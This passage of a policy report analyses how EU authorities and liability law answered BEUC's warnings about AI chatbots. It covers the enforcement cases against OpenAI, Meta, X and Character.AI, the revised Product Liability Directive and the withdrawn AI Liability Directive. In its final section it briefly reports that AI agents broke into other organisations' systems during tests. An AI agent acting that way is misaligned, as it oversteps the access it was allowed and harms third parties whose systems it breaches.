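The authorities that BEUC had addressed most directly took the least action. The CPC network's only known answer is in the European Commission's overview of July 2024, which describes BEUC's letter and the June campaign, then reports that the authorities agreed that generative AI "clearly is an area which requires further assessment". The overview lists no coordinated action on chatbots for 2022 or 2023. The network was able to run large investigations. In November 2023, seven months after the letter, it checked 576 influencers for hidden advertising and selected 358 of them for further investigation.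 No public answer from the Consumer Safety Network is known.

The available evidence does not show that BEUC prompted any of these investigations. The Italian case and the European task force began before the national appeals in June, and the French and Polish cases came from other people's complaints. BEUC may have added to the general pressure, but no authority is known to have cited it as a reason for opening a case.

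### How far existing law has worked

Existing law worked best when authorities used it to demand quick changes. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, within weeks of the Italian ban OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. The Forum also credited regulatory pressure with bringing OpenAI to Europe, but this is doubtful because OpenAI told the Court of Rome that it had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

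The Irish authority later secured changes from Meta and X without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority went to court to stop X from using posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice permanently. Italy has also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for failing to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

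Penalties have been less impressive. In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the authority had found poor information for users, a late risk assessment, and weaknesses in age checks and the protection of minors. These failings resemble those BEUC warned about in 2023, but the fine was about one hundredth of the one the court had annulled. The Garante also issued a warning about deepfakes, according to material from its annual report, Garante Privacy (2026), but addressed it to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, not to the companies that run them.

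All these cases concern personal data. BEUC's April letter was mainly about false answers, misleading advertising and risks to children. Data protection law deals with only some of these problems, and consumer law covers more. Companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers and may not make a chatbot the only way to reach them, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. But EU consumers have no general right to speak to a human. The Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the third quarter of 2026, which could create one.

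There was a reasonable case for waiting for dedicated rules. When France's authority began its review, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued against a ban and said he preferred rules that would keep new technology in line with shared principles. General laws also left companies unsure of their duties. The European Data Protection Board did not issue its opinion on training AI with personal data until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. The AI Act sets duties in advance, so authorities do not have to adapt older laws. Lawmakers also put the AI Office in charge of ChatGPT, which avoided some of the disputes over competence that defeated the Italian fine, at least for breaches of the AI Act.

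The German consumer federation vzbv, a BEUC member, saw limits in existing law. It complained in 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT were "not adequately regulated" and reached the market without an independent assessment. Older laws mostly let authorities step in after a product is on sale and do not require outside experts to test a chatbot first.

The Berlin lawyer Niko Härting told Meyer in March 2023 that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting against OpenAI during the AI Act negotiations. He was right, as the EU task force only coordinated national authorities and imposed no measures. But the Italian ban shows that a national authority could get results within weeks.

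Waiting for the AI Act would also have meant relying on a timetable that kept slipping. The law firm DLA Piper called the May 2026 deal on the omnibus the first real political acknowledgement that the Act had created major implementation problems (*Innovation Law Insights*, 2026). Even now that the Act's rules on general-purpose models are enforceable, whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using people's data to train ChatGPT remains a question for the GDPR. BEUC was therefore right that authorities should not wait, but it overestimated how much they, and especially the consumer and product safety authorities, would do.

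## Liability for harm caused by AI

People harmed by a company get nothing when an authority fines it, and they usually have to claim compensation themselves. Liability law determines what they must prove. Many respondents to BEUC's 2020 survey found it unclear who was accountable when AI caused harm. BEUC wanted companies, not consumers, to have to explain what had gone wrong.

### What a claimant has to prove

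Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for the damage its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The EU introduced these rules in its 1985 Product Liability Directive.

National law mostly governs fault-based liability. The claimant must prove the damage, the defendant's fault, and that the fault caused the damage. Fault means a deliberate or negligent act or omission, such as ignoring the safety instructions for a machine. These claims are harder to win than product liability claims, but claimants can bring them against anyone, including a bank that uses another company's software, and can recover losses that product liability does not cover.

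An opaque AI system makes every step harder. A borrower may not notice the damage because she doesn't know that a fairer system would have offered her a lower interest rate. The defect may lie in training data or in an update that she cannot inspect. If several companies built and adapted the system, she must also work out which of them was careless. In its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission considered causation especially difficult to prove, because the claimant might have to show that a specific input for which the defendant was responsible produced the specific output that harmed her.

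### BEUC's demands of January 2022

BEUC answered a Commission consultation with a paper, *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies* (2022). Its central demand was to reverse the burden of proof, so that in any case involving automated decisions or machine learning, the company would have to prove it was not liable. BEUC cited a 2018 Commission report, which found that 53% of rejected product liability claims failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and its link to the damage.

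BEUC did not think that making companies disclose technical information would be enough. Consumers may lack the skills to interpret it, companies may invoke trade secrets, and disputes over documents make a case longer and more expensive.

BEUC also wanted a wider definition of "defect" that would cover missing security updates and unintended decisions that harm consumers. The existing definition concerned physical safety, so it was unclear whether a security flaw counted if nobody was injured.

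BEUC wanted compensation for all harm, including non-material damage such as lost data. The 1985 directive covered property damage only above €500. According to the same Commission report, people did not claim in four out of five cases because their loss was below that amount.

An online marketplace was to be liable if the manufacturer or importer was unknown, if the marketplace failed to name them, or if they were outside the EU and did nothing to remedy the harm. It was also to be liable if it largely controlled the transaction.

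BEUC was less sure that AI needed a liability law of its own. It thought an ambitious revision of the Product Liability Directive could solve many of the problems, and warned that two sets of rules might overlap. If there was a second law, BEUC did not want it limited to high-risk AI, since a system that lawmakers consider low-risk can still do serious damage.

### The two proposals of September 2022

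On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive, which treated software as a product, and an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier.

The first was disclosure. A court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before the victim had sued, if the claim was plausible and the company had already refused to provide the evidence. If a company being sued ignored the order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty in question.

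The second was a presumption of causality. The claimant would still have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the system's output had harmed her. If it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the link between the fault and the output was excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence.

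The Commission decided against reversing the burden of proof because it feared that greater liability risks would hamper innovation and slow the adoption of AI. It planned to review after five years whether some AI needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

### The lawnmower and the credit score

Pachl responded on the same day in BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022). She said consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit scoring system discriminated against them. People harmed by an AI service would have to prove fault. She called this "a real let down" and said it would be practically impossible with "black box" systems.

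The table shows what each victim would have to prove under the revised Product Liability Directive as adopted (middle column) and the proposed AI Liability Directive (last column).

| Step | Owner of the shoes | Loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | The mower destroyed the shoes | The applicant suffered a loss that national law compensates, such as higher interest |
| Defect or fault | The mower was defective. The court presumes this if it obviously malfunctioned | The bank or developer breached a duty meant to prevent this harm. The court presumes this if the defendant ignores a disclosure order |
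| Causal link | The defect destroyed the shoes. The court presumes this if such damage is typical of the defect | The score caused the loss. The court presumes that the breach affected the score if this is reasonably likely |

Pachl was right that only the loan applicant must prove fault. The presumption of causality applies only after the applicant has done so, but it then removes much of the "black box" problem, since she no longer has to trace how the bank's mistake led to her score. She could also ask for evidence, because credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list. "Practically impossible" was therefore too strong, although the applicant would probably need an expert to find a breach in the documents, which was BEUC's objection to relying on disclosure.

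The proposal also did not cover harm from a human decision if the AI had only given information or advice, a weakness Pachl did not mention. A bank could argue that an employee had refused the loan after looking at the score. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, suggests that courts could have closed this gap by following the EU Court of Justice's Schufa judgment. On that reading, a decision substantially shaped by the score would not count as purely human.

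The lawnmower's owner is also less protected than the comparison implies. A mower that works properly and runs over shoes left on the grass is not defective, so the manufacturer owes nothing. Under the 1985 directive, even the owner of a defective mower could claim only if it had destroyed more than €500 worth of property.

Strict liability alone would not have helped the loan applicant. A bank that develops its own scoring system counts as a manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive, but the directive does not provide compensation for discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial loss on their own. The type of harm she suffered is therefore as much an obstacle to her claim as the burden of proof.

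### What BEUC gained and what it did not

Parliament and the Council adopted the revised law in October 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its definition of a product includes software. According to the preamble in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), this covers AI systems, whether people install them or use them online. The law also covers free services that a company supplies commercially, for example in return for personal data. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt.

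The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book. It is unclear how courts will apply this rule to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The developer could argue that the advice is information, while the patient could argue that the software is unsafe.

BEUC got much of what it wanted on defects. Courts still judge whether a product is defective by its safety, but they must now consider its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects that arise later from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as they control the software. They can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. BEUC had called this defence incompatible with digital products. It could matter for AI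 because developers cannot always predict how their systems will behave.

BEUC won substantial help for consumers with the burden of proof, but not a reversal of it. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if proportionate, to present it in an understandable form, which partly answers BEUC's concern about consumers' skills. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company does not comply, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

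Another presumption covers complex cases. If the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that it is likely. The preamble gives AI as an example and adds that the claimant need not explain how the system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive removes the €500 threshold and covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. A data leak does not count as data loss, and victims who can restore their files from a backup for free may have no loss to claim for. Victims can claim for pain and suffering only as far as national law allows.

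The exclusion of financial loss matters for AI agents because they can act on a person's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries and lost data but not for lost money. In October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses.

BEUC gained least on marketplaces. A platform is liable only if an average consumer would think that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU within a month. BEUC had wanted platforms to be liable whenever a foreign manufacturer ignored a claim. Platforms that store and ship goods can also be liable as logistics companies when a foreign manufacturer has no importer or representative in the EU.

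### Which products and countries the new rules reach

Countries must apply the directive by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies release after 8 December, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. An AI system released in 2025 therefore normally falls under the old rules, but the law treats it as a new product if an update or continued learning changes it substantially, and courts will have to decide which updates meet that test.

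Many countries are late in transposing the EU product liability directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about September 2026 and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition*. Baird (2026) listed seven countries that had not published a draft: Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania.

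Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the law takes effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a country misses the deadline, consumers generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

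The rules may also vary by country more than the EU intended. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Faegre Drinker, found that draft national laws differed on undiscoverable defects, non-material damage and disclosure.

### The end of the AI Liability Directive

Parliament paused work on the AI Liability Directive until the AI Act was finished. In September 2024 its research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability. The Commission instead announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog considers American pressure a possible influence but notes that the proposal was already in trouble.

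Parliament was divided as well. In May 2025, its internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary and urged the lead committee, legal affairs, to propose rejecting it. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member leading the work, had still been planning a vote for early 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

Industry had been cautious since the consultation of 2021 and 2022, when most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate and businesses also warned against fully reversing the burden of proof. The Commission's proposal contained neither measure. Smaller companies were relatively open to easing the burden of proof. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle. Clearer rules could have helped them, though the proposal would have left most differences between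 national laws in place.

In BEUC's *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025), Reyna responded to the announcement by saying that the Commission "must not listen to industry interests only". On 7 April, BEUC and five other organisations, including Mozilla and ARTICLE 19, asked the responsible commissioners to start preparing new AI liability rules. In their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they said the rules would close legal gaps and prevent national laws from diverging. BEUC had doubted in 2022 that a separate law was necessary, but by 2025 the revised Product Liability Directive left out discrimination and financial loss. The Commission formally withdrew its proposal in October 2025.

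The loan applicant must now rely mainly on national fault rules, without the proposed presumption or right to evidence. She may also have a claim under the GDPR if the lender misused her data. National courts differ on how much a company must reveal. In 2014, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit scoring formula as a trade secret.

### The dispute of October 2026

The debate revived after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba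 Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation, and the AI Act gives individuals no right to it. The revised Product Liability Directive does not fill this gap for the recent break-ins either. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and it may not apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

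Bringing back the 2022 proposal unchanged would help only partly. It covered companies as victims, but they would still have had to prove fault. They could have demanded evidence only about high-risk systems, and many general-purpose agents are not high-risk.

The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, named Voss among the members who saw gaps in the law. The Commission has shown little interest in a new proposal. At a summit in Dublin that month, its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.
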